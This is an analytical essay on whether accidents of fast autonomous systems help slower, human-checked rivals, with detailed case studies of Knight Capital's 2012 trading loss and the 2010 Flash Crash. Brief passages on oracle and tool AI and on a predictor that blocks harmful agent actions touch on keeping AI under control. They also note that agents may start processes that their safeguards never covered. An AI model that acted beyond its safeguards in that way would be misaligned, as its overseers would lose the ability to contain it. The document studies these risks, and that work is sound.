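# Accidents of autonomous rivals as an advantage for slower actors

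## What is the argument that rivals' accidents help slower actors?

Anyone who hands decisions to a computer must choose whether it will act or only advise. A trading program can send orders to the exchange or suggest them to a trader. An air defence battery can fire at a track on its radar or show the track to an officer and wait. AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks with software tools, can delete files and pay invoices on their own or draft those steps for someone to approve. Acting directly is faster, sometimes by a factor of thousands. This gives a speed advantage, because whoever acts sooner or more often than a rival can take the trade or the shot first. A human-checked actor, one whose consequential actions need a person's approval before they take effect, gives up part of the speed advantage.

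An actor that keeps people checking its machines may regain some advantage over faster rivals, because machines that act too fast for people to follow also go wrong too fast for people to follow. The usual example is Knight Capital, the American trading firm that faulty software nearly ruined in 2012. If such accidents happen to fast actors often enough and do enough damage, a slower competitor could come out ahead by avoiding them. The argument appeals to anyone who wants companies and armies to keep people in charge, since it would mean that self-interest already pushes them to do so. That appeal is a reason to check the argument carefully, as it makes several claims that could each be wrong independently.

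### Three kinds of human control

The standard terms for human control of autonomous systems come from the debate about weapons. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, sorts systems by what a person can do once the machine is running. With a human in the loop, the machine stops after each task until a person approves the next step. With a human on the loop, it continues by itself while a person watches and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can see what it is doing and intervene in time.

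These labels describe a person's formal role, but speed can take away the control that the role implies. Scharre's example is a self-driving car with a steering wheel and brake for the passenger. The brake is a real safeguard at walking pace if the passenger is attentive. At highway speed in dense traffic, with the passenger looking elsewhere, it gives only an illusion of control, because the passenger is still nominally on the loop but has no time to intervene.

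### Why the same fault does more harm at speed

A household thermostat runs without human supervision whenever its owner goes out, and this worries no one because a broken thermostat can't do much. The concern is how much harm a failing system can do before a person can correct it, which Scharre calls its damage potential. This depends partly on the inherent hazard of the task and surroundings. A car on a closed track, for example, is less dangerous than the same car among pedestrians. Damage potential also depends on the time from failure to correction, which includes noticing the fault, working out what to do and getting the command through. The other factors are the system's speed of action, its range and ammunition if it is a weapon, and the number of identical systems in use, since a software flaw in one is probably in all of them.

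Scharre gives no formula, but for a fault that makes every action wrong, the relation is roughly a product:

damage ≈ harm per wrong action × actions per minute × minutes until correction × number of identical systems

If each wrong action costs $100 and people need ten minutes to find and stop the fault, a system that acts twice a minute makes 20 wrong actions and loses $2,000. The same faulty software running at 50 actions a second makes 30,000 wrong actions and loses $3 million, and ten identical copies lose $30 million. The fault and the reaction time are the same in all three cases. A person who must approve each step can reduce the loss further by shortening the ten minutes, because the machine stops after every step and the person may notice the fault by the third odd request.

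A system that makes 1,500 times as many mistakes per minute when broken also makes 1,500 times as many good trades per minute when it works. Damage potential therefore shows that a fast actor's worst day is worse, but not that the fast actor loses overall.

Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked. The Harpy stays in the air for more than two and a half hours and searches a wide area for radars by itself. If both mistook friendly radars for hostile ones, the HARM would hit one only if it came into the missile's narrow view during the short flight, and the crew could hold the remaining missiles after one bad shot. The Harpy would have far longer to find a wrong target, and the crew might be unable to call back the ones already flying. A hypothetical drone with several missiles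 and no human in the loop would be worse still, because it could keep hitting the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

The sharpest difference between machines and people may be the number of identical systems. A fleet of machines running the same software could all make exactly the same mistake at once. Scharre thinks this is extremely unlikely with thousands of soldiers, since people make mistakes constantly but in different ways. The same point applies to AI agents. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools built for them, notes that when agents replace people, their actions are often both faster and more alike, because the agents had similar training.

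### Normal accidents, and what rivals add to them

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the classic reason to doubt that a fast actor can test its systems until the faults are gone. In a system that is complex (its parts interact in ways nobody foresaw) and tightly coupled (one failure sets off the next with no slack in between), small faults will eventually combine into a large one. Perrow called this a "normal accident" because it results from the system's design, though such accidents can still be rare.

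His textbook case, which Scharre retells, is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but a valve they needed had been left closed, and a repair tag hanging from other equipment hid the warning light. A relief valve then opened to release steam and stuck open, and its indicator also failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes. They were in the control room the whole time, so the case is evidence against relying too much on human supervision as well as against careless automation.

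Even a rare error becomes nearly certain with heavy use. A weapon that wrongly fires on a friendly aircraft in one encounter out of 10,000 would do so about 300 times over three million encounters. People are also bad at estimating such odds in advance. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, he found that estimates of the chance of disaster ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The argument about slower actors depends on something like this misjudgment, because a fast actor that judged its accident risk correctly would slow down to a pace that was still worth the risk, leaving its rivals little to gain from its mistakes.

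In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Jackson (2026) applies Perrow's theory to AI agents. Companies are putting agents into systems that are already complex and tightly coupled, and agents can misbehave as quickly as they act, so Jackson advises planning for normal accidents to keep happening.

In a market or a war, unlike at a nuclear plant, some of the people involved would be glad to see a system fail, and Scharre lists several causes of failure that this adds. Competitors hide their systems from each other, so nobody can test how two of them will interact. The Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, may have come partly from such an interaction. Opponents also send a system false data, break into it, or learn how it behaves and exploit that. A rival can therefore cause such an "accident"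 deliberately, so the slower side is less of a bystander than the argument implies.

Haste makes rivals' accidents more likely. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which firms race for a large prize that goes to whoever is first. It predicts that risk rises with the number of firms. Each firm might prefer a slower race, but none can easily slow down alone. However, in the model, a credible commitment to slower, safer development can sometimes benefit the firm that makes it.

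### The dispute over AI that only advises

The extreme case of human checking is an AI that never acts. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions. They wanted to use a machine more intelligent than people without giving it power over events, and found that even this narrow design is hard to control. Around the same time, the charity researcher Holden Karnofsky proposed a milder version called "tool AI". A tool works out which action would best serve a goal and shows the user its reasoning, whereas an agent goes on to take the action. Karnofsky thought builders could nearly always separate working out an action from taking it, and leave out the second step.

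The best-known reply is Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that agents will beat tools both in the market and in intelligence. The market argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the gain from speeding up one step of a process is limited by that step's share of the total time. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading decision, better software can at most double the overall speed. If the person accounts for nine-tenths, even a perfect machine gains only 11 percent. So the better the machine gets, the more the human check slows the process compared with full automation. Branwen gives still more weight to the intelligence argument, which is that agents learn better because they can choose which data to gather and try things out. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting human moves and passed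 it by playing against itself.

On this view Knight Capital's disaster was no surprise, because no firm in high-frequency trading (automated trading that places and cancels orders within fractions of a second) could stay profitable with many people in the loop. Branwen sees such accidents as part of competing and expects firms to keep accepting them. But the essay leaves room for the argument that accidents help slower actors. Branwen expects users to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", and grants that fear of rare disasters, or of many systems failing together, may slow or stop their adoption. Whether accidents ever make agents considerably worse is an empirical question that the essay doesn't try to settle. Eric Drexler also disagrees with Branwen about the economics, and in a 2019 report that Branwen lists as further reading, he expects narrow tools to win in the market.

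*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the advice-only idea a more technical form. It describes a system that estimates how probable statements are and has no stake in what follows from its answers. Other software can still act, but the predictor checks each proposed action and blocks those with too high a chance of harm. This would keep a check in place without waiting for a person, which is one way around Amdahl's law. The paper's safety proof addresses the risk that the predictor acquires goals of its own, but not mistakes from too little data or computing power, which often lead to ordinary accidents.

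### Four claims to test

No published work appears to state the whole argument, that a human-checked actor can beat a faster autonomous one because of the faster one's accidents. Scharre supplies most of the mechanism but writes about the danger to whoever uses the weapon. The study compares an autonomous weapon with a human-approved version of the same weapon, and it never claims that slower rivals win. Spelled out, the argument needs four claims, and it needs all of them:

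1. Fast autonomous actors have costlier accidents than human-checked ones.
2. Human checks avert those accidents or limit the damage.
3. The cost falls on the actor that erred, so its rivals gain.
4. The cost exceeds what speed had earned.

Scharre's analysis supports the first claim only in part. It gives good reason to expect a larger loss per failure, but it allows that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, so total losses could be higher or lower. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that risk rises as people cede control, because an agent can start processes that its human-made safeguards never covered. The paper bases this argument on how agents work and does not support it with a count of accidents.

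On the second claim, Scharre is more modest than some people who cite the study. The person in the loop is a fail-safe who keeps one bad action from being repeated fifty times, but may well not prevent the first. People do sometimes prevent it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and reported a malfunction. But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot operator approved the shot that killed a British aircrew. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that people tend to trust automated systems more than they should, and that many decisions come too fast for human approval. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that long use of AI erodes the skills that oversight needs. If they are right,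 human checks protect an actor less the more it relies on AI.

The third claim requires that the loss stay with the actor that caused it and that customers, money or territory then move to its rivals. Friendly fire, which militaries call fratricide, seems to meet the first condition, because one side destroys its own forces. Scharre also names civilian deaths and unintended escalation, and escalation harms the careful side too. Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) makes the related point that stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, while battlefields have no such mechanism.

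Jackson comes closest to the fourth claim and to the argument as a whole. In a race to adopt advanced AI, "the winner's disaster could quickly become the runner(s)-up's advantage", because the benefit left after accidents matters most over time. In Jackson's example, a runner-up starts late but has accident costs 5 percent lower than the leader's, and eventually overtakes it. How soon this happens depends heavily on the size of those costs. Suppose that AI earns each side 100 a year and the runner-up starts one year late. If accidents cost the leader 90 a year, the runner-up catches up a little over three years after the leader began, but if they cost the leader 10 a year, catching up takes 181 years.

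Even the quick version of the argument overstates how well a human-checked actor would do. Jackson's runner-up gets the same technology later and then earns as much from it as the leader does. Jackson recommends approval steps among other precautions, but an actor that waits for a person at every consequential step is slowed down every year. Its savings on accidents have to make up for that continuing loss of speed, which the runner-up in the illustration doesn't face.

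## What went wrong at Knight Capital, and who gained?

Knight Capital's accident is a good first test of these claims because the regulator documented its causes closely and much of the money can be traced. Knight was a market maker, which means it stood ready to buy shares from anyone selling and sell to anyone buying, and earned the small difference between the two prices. Retail brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E-Trade sent it their customers' orders, and computers did nearly all of the trading. Knight accounted for 11 percent of American stock trading in early 2012, according to *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012). Six weeks before the accident, Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce (2012), told a congressional committee that the firm made about four million share trades a day.

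### Old code and a missed server

On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opened its Retail Liquidity Program, which let trading firms offer small investors slightly better prices than the public quotes. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* describes the programme as partly an attempt to win back business from Knight and similar firms. Knight had to change its software to let its customers use the programme.

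The fullest account of what followed is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The software was an order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller orders for the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the router once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

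For the new NYSE programme, Knight reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight planned to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that the flag could only start the new code. It installed that code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers, where the flag still started Power Peg.

An unused function is harmless on its own, even without its counter, and a server that lacks an update would normally just lack a feature. Together, these faults produced something close to Perrow's normal accident, although the SEC thought ordinary precautions would have prevented it.

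When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending small orders for each customer order it received, long after it had bought or sold enough. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customer orders were complete, but the router never received that information. In 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, as many trades as Knight normally made in a day. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it didn't own and now had to buy.

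Knight lost money because its own orders moved prices against it. Its heavy buying pushed prices up, and it later had to sell the same shares for less. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Shares of Wizzard Software, a small company, rose from $3.50 to more than $14 (Rexrode, 2012, *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*). Knight announced a loss of $440 million the next day, and the final loss was just over $460 million.

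These numbers fit the damage potential formula. The average loss was only about $115 per trade, but the router made roughly 89,000 trades a minute for 45 minutes.

### What people saw, and what they did

Knight lacked some human checks. It didn't require a second technician to review changes to the router's software, and nobody did. It also had no written plan for a malfunctioning router, including no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market.

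Other checks also failed. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system emailed a group of Knight staff messages that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened an hour and a half later, but Knight had not designed them as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them.

The firm's main risk monitor, PMON, depended entirely on people watching it. When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing enforced it. PMON didn't display the limit or sound an alarm when Knight exceeded it. In heavy trading, PMON's figures also lagged and became inaccurate. Because the account also held positions from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

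Knight's staff were therefore formally on the loop. People noticed the symptom early and spent most of the 45 minutes looking for its cause, so the usual explanation, that the machine was too fast for anyone to notice, is only partly right.

The technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading, and one of their attempts also made things worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began to run Power Peg as well. This turned one faulty server into as many as eight, though undoing the latest change is a sensible first response to a failed update. The SEC doesn't say when they did this or how much it added to the loss. Disconnecting the router would have lost Knight some business that morning, but it wouldn't have required them to find the fault first.

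### Would human approval have stopped the loss?

A person approving every trade would almost certainly have noticed the same order coming back hundreds of times, but Knight could not have run its business that way. If each approval took five seconds, four million trades a day would need about 850 people approving trades continuously from the opening bell to the close. Knight had about 1,400 employees, and its customers expected their trades within a fraction of a second.

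A person could practically have reviewed 212 of the customers' orders instead, but this would not have helped, because the orders were genuine and a careful reviewer would have approved every one. The fault came later, when the router turned them into trades. The placement of a human check in a process can therefore matter more than whether there is one.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the software installation could have revealed the missed server and averted the accident. A second technician might need an hour for this before each release, but the check would not slow the router's trading afterwards.

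An automatic limit would also have contained the loss. Knight's unwanted positions grew to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. If the account's $2 million limit had automatically stopped trading, the router would have halted within seconds, or perhaps within a minute if the trading began slowly. Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its position, and at that rate it would have lost about $140,000 on a $2 million position. The SEC also suggested a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have caught the fault directly.

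The safeguards Knight lacked did not require new technology. One of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies that lost too much. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem without checking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. An American rule already required brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls against such orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under that rule.

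Knight's loss gives only limited support to the claim that human checks avert accidents. Having a person approve every trade would have prevented the loss but made the business unworkable. A second technician and an enforced limit would have prevented nearly all of it without slowing trading much, so a fast rival could adopt both and keep its speed.

Some fast rivals seem to have avoided Knight's mistake. Stephen Gandel reported in Fortune a week after the accident that Knight's competitors did not appear to have had similar problems with the NYSE programme. By about 10 August, according to Financial Advisor's *Bats Plans Retail Stock Program to Rival NYSE Initiative*, the exchange counted several high-frequency trading firms as active in the programme, including Getco, Hudson River Trading and Virtu. They may not all have traded on the first morning, but they competed at the same speeds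 as Knight and connected to the same programme within days.

Haste may have played a part. Gandel counted 35 changes to the NYSE's trading rules that year and 93 to Nasdaq's, and the trading consultant Christopher Nagy wanted exchanges to slow down so that firms had time to test. The SEC had approved the retail programme only in early July. But the NYSE had published the details the previous October, and Knight had tested the system successfully earlier in 2012.

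### Where the money went

When a trading firm overpays for a stock, the seller gains, so much of Knight's loss went to other traders. The NYSE cancelled trades in only six stocks. The SEC refused Knight permission to undo many more trades, according to an Associated Press report in the Lincoln Daily News (2012), so most of those who had traded with Knight kept their gains.

Nobody has published a list of these counterparties. Fortune reported that other traders' computers detected the burst of activity and joined in. This is plausible, since few people could have worked out what was happening and acted on it before Knight stopped the router at about 10:15. But some gains must have gone to ordinary investors who happened to be selling at the right moment, while other investors lost money by buying at the inflated prices. *The Markets Are Totally Fine. Really* (2012), by Themis Trading, a brokerage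 critical of high-frequency trading, disputed that only Knight had lost money. It said that the false prices had triggered some investors' standing instructions to sell after a price fall, and that some funds had higher trading costs.

Goldman Sachs took over the unwanted positions that same day, according to a person with knowledge of the deal cited in *Knight rescued after $400M cash infusion from clients* (Goff, 2012). *All Eyes On Knight Capital Group Inc. (NYSE:KCG) Now After Recent Turmoil* (The Markets Are Open, 2012), a blog post relaying CNBC's unnamed sources, adds that Goldman bought them in one block after the market closed. Goldman could bargain hard because Knight was in a hurry and some of the stocks were difficult to sell. Its profit was probably far smaller than the $440 million that the post gives as its charge. That figure was Knight's entire trading loss, and much of it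 probably arose in the morning, when Knight's own trades moved prices against it.

Of all the gains, those of the investors who rescued Knight are the easiest to estimate. Knight's loss exceeded the $365 million in cash it had held at the end of June and equaled roughly two years' pre-tax income from its market-making business. Over the following weekend it negotiated a rescue with six firms: the investment banks Jefferies, Stephens and Stifel, the private equity firm Blackstone, the broker TD Ameritrade, and Getco. They paid $400 million for securities convertible into about 267 million shares, or 73 percent of the company, at $1.50 each. Knight's shares had closed at $4.05 on the Friday before the deal.

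Knight's shares closed at $2.64 in mid-October, according to *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012). At that price the investors' shares would have been worth about $700 million, a paper gain of $300 million in ten weeks. Jefferies, which led the group, booked $103 million in trading revenue from its stake by the end of August, according to City AM's *Jefferies earnings boosted by bank's stake in Knight Capital*. These gains came at the expense of Knight's existing shareholders, who were left with about 27 percent of the firm.

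Two of the rescuers, TD Ameritrade and Stifel, were also Knight's customers. Stifel had sent Knight 38 percent of its market orders in NYSE-listed shares in the previous quarter. David Whitcomb, who had founded a competing firm, told Goff that customers wanted to keep several market makers in business so that they would keep competing. A large firm's customers may therefore prefer to pay for its survival, which is an obstacle for rivals hoping to profit from its collapse.

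### Where the orders went

Competitors gained business for a while. On the day of the accident, Knight asked clients to send their orders elsewhere, and E-Trade and the fund company Vanguard were still doing so a day later. The brokers TD Ameritrade and Scottrade returned within two days, and E-Trade within five. Vanguard and Fidelity were still away on 3 August. Fidelity's absence mattered because it normally sent about a third of its orders through Knight.

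Knight's total trading volume fell by just over a third from July to August, while volume in the whole market fell by just under 10 percent, according to Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital*. Knight's share of the market therefore shrank by more than a quarter. Volume fell further, by 44 percent, on Knight Match, a private trading venue popular with high-frequency traders, so those traders may have been among the first customers to leave.

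The damage to Knight's business didn't last as long as the damage to its shareholders. ABI's *Knight Not Likely to Shed Major Business Units CEO Says* reports that Joyce, the chief executive, later said volumes were back to normal. He had reason to reassure customers, and in October Knight wrote off $143 million for its weaker brand and competitive position. But excluding the accident and other one-off items, it made a small profit in the same quarter.

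Financial Planning's *Knight's Shining Armor* names Knight's main competitors for retail brokers' orders as UBS, Citadel and Citigroup, so they probably received most of the diverted business. All three handled such orders by computer. The NYSE's retail programme also grew after the accident, but this was at most a small gain for a more traditional exchange, because the programme was still tiny and the firms trading in it included the same high-frequency traders. On 9 August, investors traded about 2.7 million shares through it, while Knight had traded 397 million by mistake in 45 minutes.

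Getco gained in more ways than any other competitor. On 6 August it temporarily took over Knight's role as a designated market maker, a firm responsible for orderly trading in particular stocks, for about 680 securities on two NYSE markets. Hedgeweek's *Knight Capital to resume NYSE and NYSE MKT designated market maker responsibilities* (2012) reported that Knight would have the role back a week later. Getco's lasting gain came from investing in Knight's rescue. Getco and Virtu, another electronic market maker, both later bid for the whole of Knight. Getco won, and the two firms merged in July 2013 in a deal that City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* valued at $1.4 billion. The merged company then recorded a gain of $128 million on Getco's earlier investment.

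Getco was weak by then. Themis Trading, citing the merged firm's filings, noted that Getco's share of American stock trading had fallen from about 19 percent in 2009 to about 3 percent in the second quarter of 2013, and that its market-making business was losing money. Getco had suffered no accident like Knight's, yet it had lost far more of its market share than Knight did in August 2012. Themis blamed Getco's poor profits on low trading volumes and calm markets.

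None of the firms known to have gained was a slower market maker that had people approve its trades. The firms that competed for Knight's orders were automated, and Getco and Virtu were among the fastest. People did make the decisions at Goldman and among the rescue investors, negotiating over hours or days, but they profited because they had cash when Knight urgently needed it. A slow market maker without spare cash would have gained nothing from the rescue, and Getco, despite its speed, invested on the same terms as the others.

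Fast firms could also learn from the accident without suffering the loss themselves. In *HFT firms 'learned a lot' from Knight Capital loss*, Marc Vesecky, chief risk officer of the high-frequency trading firm Tower Research Capital, said that high-frequency traders had learned from it, and he listed Tower's own controls. If other firms did the same, Knight's loss made its fast competitors safer and left slower ones with less to gain from the next accident.

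## What happened in the 2010 Flash Crash, and who paid?

The Flash Crash came from many firms' programs reacting to one another, and much of the cost fell on people who had done nothing to cause it. Knight Capital, by contrast, paid for most of the loss its own software caused. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No economic news could explain the swing, as Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) note in *The Flash Crash*.

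Staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. They released preliminary findings after twelve days and a full report on 30 September. Both appear in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

### From one sale to the whole market

Share prices had been falling since the morning because investors worried about European government debt, especially Greece's. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes the early losses as significant but not extraordinary. But by mid-afternoon, prices were swinging widely and sellers were having trouble finding buyers.

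At 2:32 pm in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that rises and falls with the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The company owned shares, and if the market fell further, its gains on the contracts would roughly offset its losses on the shares. It executed only sell orders between 2:32 and 2:51, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*.

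A program handled the sale, aiming to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. Selling such a small share of volume can still overwhelm a market, because volume counts how often contracts change hands and can rise without anyone new wanting to own them. At the average volume of the three previous days, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken two hours and twenty minutes to complete the order. On 6 May it finished in about 19 minutes.

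High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. They avoid holding much, so they soon began reselling the contracts, often to each other. The joint report called this "hot potato" trading. According to a passage of the report quoted by Themis Trading, these traders traded 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, a third of all trading, though their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000. Each resale added to the volume, and higher volume made the fund's program sell faster.

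By 2:45:28 the price of E-minis had fallen 5.1 percent in 13 minutes, and waiting buy orders totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-minis trade, then paused trading for five seconds. The exchange had designed it to act when the next trades would set off a cascade of standing sell orders. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause, so new buy orders could build up before trading resumed with an auction. The price steadied and rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes. Five seconds gives people little time to decide anything, so the safeguard seems to have worked without human judgement, as an enforced limit could have done at Knight.

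Some shares fared worst after the futures had begun to recover. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, had been buying cheap E-mini futures and selling shares or exchange-traded funds (ETFs, funds that trade like shares), which spread the selling to the stock market. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro (2010), explained in *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* that many of the programs that normally offered to buy shares would pull back or withdraw after an abnormal price move.

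In some stocks, the only offers left were "stub quotes". Some market makers had posted these at absurd prices, such as a penny or $100,000, to meet a formal duty to quote, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The market makers never expected anyone to accept them, but automated sell orders did. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. About 70 percent of the securities that fell this far were ETFs. But about 86 percent of all securities stayed within 10 percent of their 2:40 price, and by 3:08 most prices were close to normal again.

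### How the fastest traders behaved

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2014) used the CFTC's confidential record of every regular E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including the accounts on both sides of each trade. They identified accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little, and called the 16 most active High Frequency Traders and the other 179 Market Makers. A High Frequency Trader traded about 30 times as often as a Market Maker. The comparison is useful here because both groups did much the same job at different speeds, although many of the slower accounts probably used computers too.

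The fast accounts stayed in the futures market. Their share of trading fell from 34 to 29 percent, but total volume had doubled, so they traded about three-quarters more contracts than on an average day earlier that week. In the version published in 2017, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the relation between these accounts' holdings and prices was the same during the fall as on the three previous days, so the programs were following their usual pattern.

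Their usual behaviour made the fall worse. When the last buy orders at a price are about to run out, fast traders can sell to those buyers first, leaving slower sellers with the next price down. For an E-mini, that price is only $12.50 worse per contract, and in a calm market this practice doesn't push prices steadily in one direction. But when thousands of contracts are for sale and there are few buyers, it speeds up a fall already under way. Shortly before the pause, the 16 accounts rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, as prices dropped sharply. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but contributed to it.

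The slower market makers tended to buy while the price was still falling, and the study describes such traders as being "run over" by price moves. Their losses may have been modest. The group never held more than about 1,500 contracts, and the full 5.1 percent fall would have cost about $4 million on a position of that size, though repeated bad trades could have added to this. The study could not estimate what fast trading costs slower market makers in general, because the CFTC shut off academic access to the data after the first results appeared.

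In a 2011 speech to the fund industry's trade association, recorded in ICI's *SEC Chairman* (2011), Schapiro called 6 May a "very profitable day" for high-frequency traders. They accounted for half of the market's volume and sold more than they bought. Some of these firms may have lost money, but as a group they seem to have profited from an accident that their own speed had made worse.

### The dispute over causes

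The joint report's critics mostly objected to the weight it gave to the fund company's sale. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that not everyone in the market believed the official account. Themis Trading thought that a market should be able to absorb a seller who makes up 9 percent of volume. It also pointed out that the program sold only 35,000 of its contracts during the fall and the other 40,000 during the recovery. Of the 35,000, the program sold 17,000 passively, by naming a price and waiting for a buyer. Themis instead blamed the high-frequency traders' hot-potato trading. The preliminary findings give this view some support, since they mention that the same seller and others had made hedges of similar size before.

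But the sale was large compared with what the usual buyers could hold. Even the 18,000 contracts that the program sold aggressively were three times the largest combined position the fast accounts and market makers held during the four days. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that, in the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The price had to fall until someone was willing to buy the difference.

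The data company Nanex went further than Themis and argued that the fund company's program never accepted an existing buyer's price. But Menkveld and Yueshen, in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which take whatever price is available. They suggest that arbitrage may have broken down between E-minis and the largest ETF that tracks the same index, which would have cut the futures market off from buyers elsewhere just when they were needed. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara suggest that the market was already fragile. They measured how risky it was for market makers to trade with whoever was sending orders, and found abnormal levels of this risk for hours before the crash.

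These explanations are mostly compatible. In *Crash Cart*, a statement issued the day after the joint report, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) said that there was "no one culprit".

In April 2015 the American authorities accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of manipulating E-mini prices on the day of the crash. The alleged technique, spoofing, is to place large orders and cancel them before anyone can accept them, so that other traders' programs detect heavy selling and lower their prices. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing. In a comment on the case, the data company IHS Markit agreed with the CNBC reporter Bob Pisani that Sarao was a small contributor and not the main cause, given the scale of the fall and of the trading. The company also found it troubling that the case had taken five years to build.

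Sarao's case illustrates the earlier point that opponents can exploit how a system reacts. One person with an improved version of commercial software could mislead the programs of much larger firms. But if this added to the crash, he harmed everyone who had to sell that afternoon, most of whom had nothing to do with those firms.

### An accident without an owner

On 6 May nearly every program did what its owner had set it up to do, whereas Knight's router did something nobody at Knight wanted. The fund company's program kept to 9 percent of trading volume, the high-frequency traders kept their holdings small, and the programs quoting share prices withdrew when conditions looked dangerous. Each rule is defensible on its own, but the crash came from their combination, which no single firm could have tested. Arbitrage then spread the trouble between markets within minutes. The crash fits Perrow's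 idea of a normal accident better than Knight's preventable error does.

The closest thing to a single firm's error was the fund company's decision to sell without a price limit. A person watching the sale would probably have stopped or slowed it when the price began to collapse, which might have prevented or softened the crash. This would have saved money for the company, but also for thousands of strangers whose losses it never had to cover. The company therefore had less reason to have someone watch the sale than the total damage would justify. At Knight, by contrast, a second technician would have protected mainly Knight.

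### Who lost money

The fund company lost about $41 million for every 1 percent that its average selling price fell below the price at 2:32, or about $120 million if the average was 3 percent lower. It sold the contracts to offset a fall in the shares it held, but the shares soon recovered, so the hedge had little to offset. The loss would have fallen on investors in the company's funds.

Individual investors with stop-loss orders were probably hit hardest for their size. A stop-loss order is a standing instruction to sell a share if it drops to a chosen price. It limits losses when prices fall gradually, but it doesn't guarantee the chosen price. In an example from Financial Advisor, a $40 share with a stop at $30 is sold for $20 if the price drops straight from $40 to $20.

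Schapiro estimated that the crash triggered more than $2 billion of individuals' stop-loss orders in half an hour. If each sold at 10 percent below that day's closing price, their owners lost over $200 million. She offered the loss figure as an illustration and called the 10 percent assumption very conservative. It may be less conservative than she thought, because more than 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10 percent of their 2:40 prices. But stop-loss orders sell only after a price has dropped, so they probably got worse prices than most.

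Some of these investors also had to pay tax on the forced sale. In an interview with Schapiro, Marketplace (2011) mentioned listeners who received huge tax bills after their shares were sold automatically. Even a sale at a poor price can produce a large taxable gain if the owner bought the shares years earlier for much less.

These investors were otherwise slow and might look at their shares once a month. They lost money because they had left one decision to an automatic order that nobody would check when it executed. A slow actor can therefore suffer an automation accident without ever having benefited from a speed advantage.

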